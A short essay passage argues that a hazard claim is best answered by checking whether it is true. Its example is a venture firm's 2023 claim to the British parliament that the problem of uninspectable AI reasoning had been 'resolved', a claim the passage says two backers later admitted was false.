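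An argument that addresses a hazard claim directly, rather than the motive behind it, still has to be true. In 2023, Andreessen's firm told the British parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, and the programmer John Carmack, who had signed a letter to President Biden making the same claim, later admitted that it was false. Critics could have pointed to the firm's investments, but they did better by checking the claim against what researchers could explain about their models.
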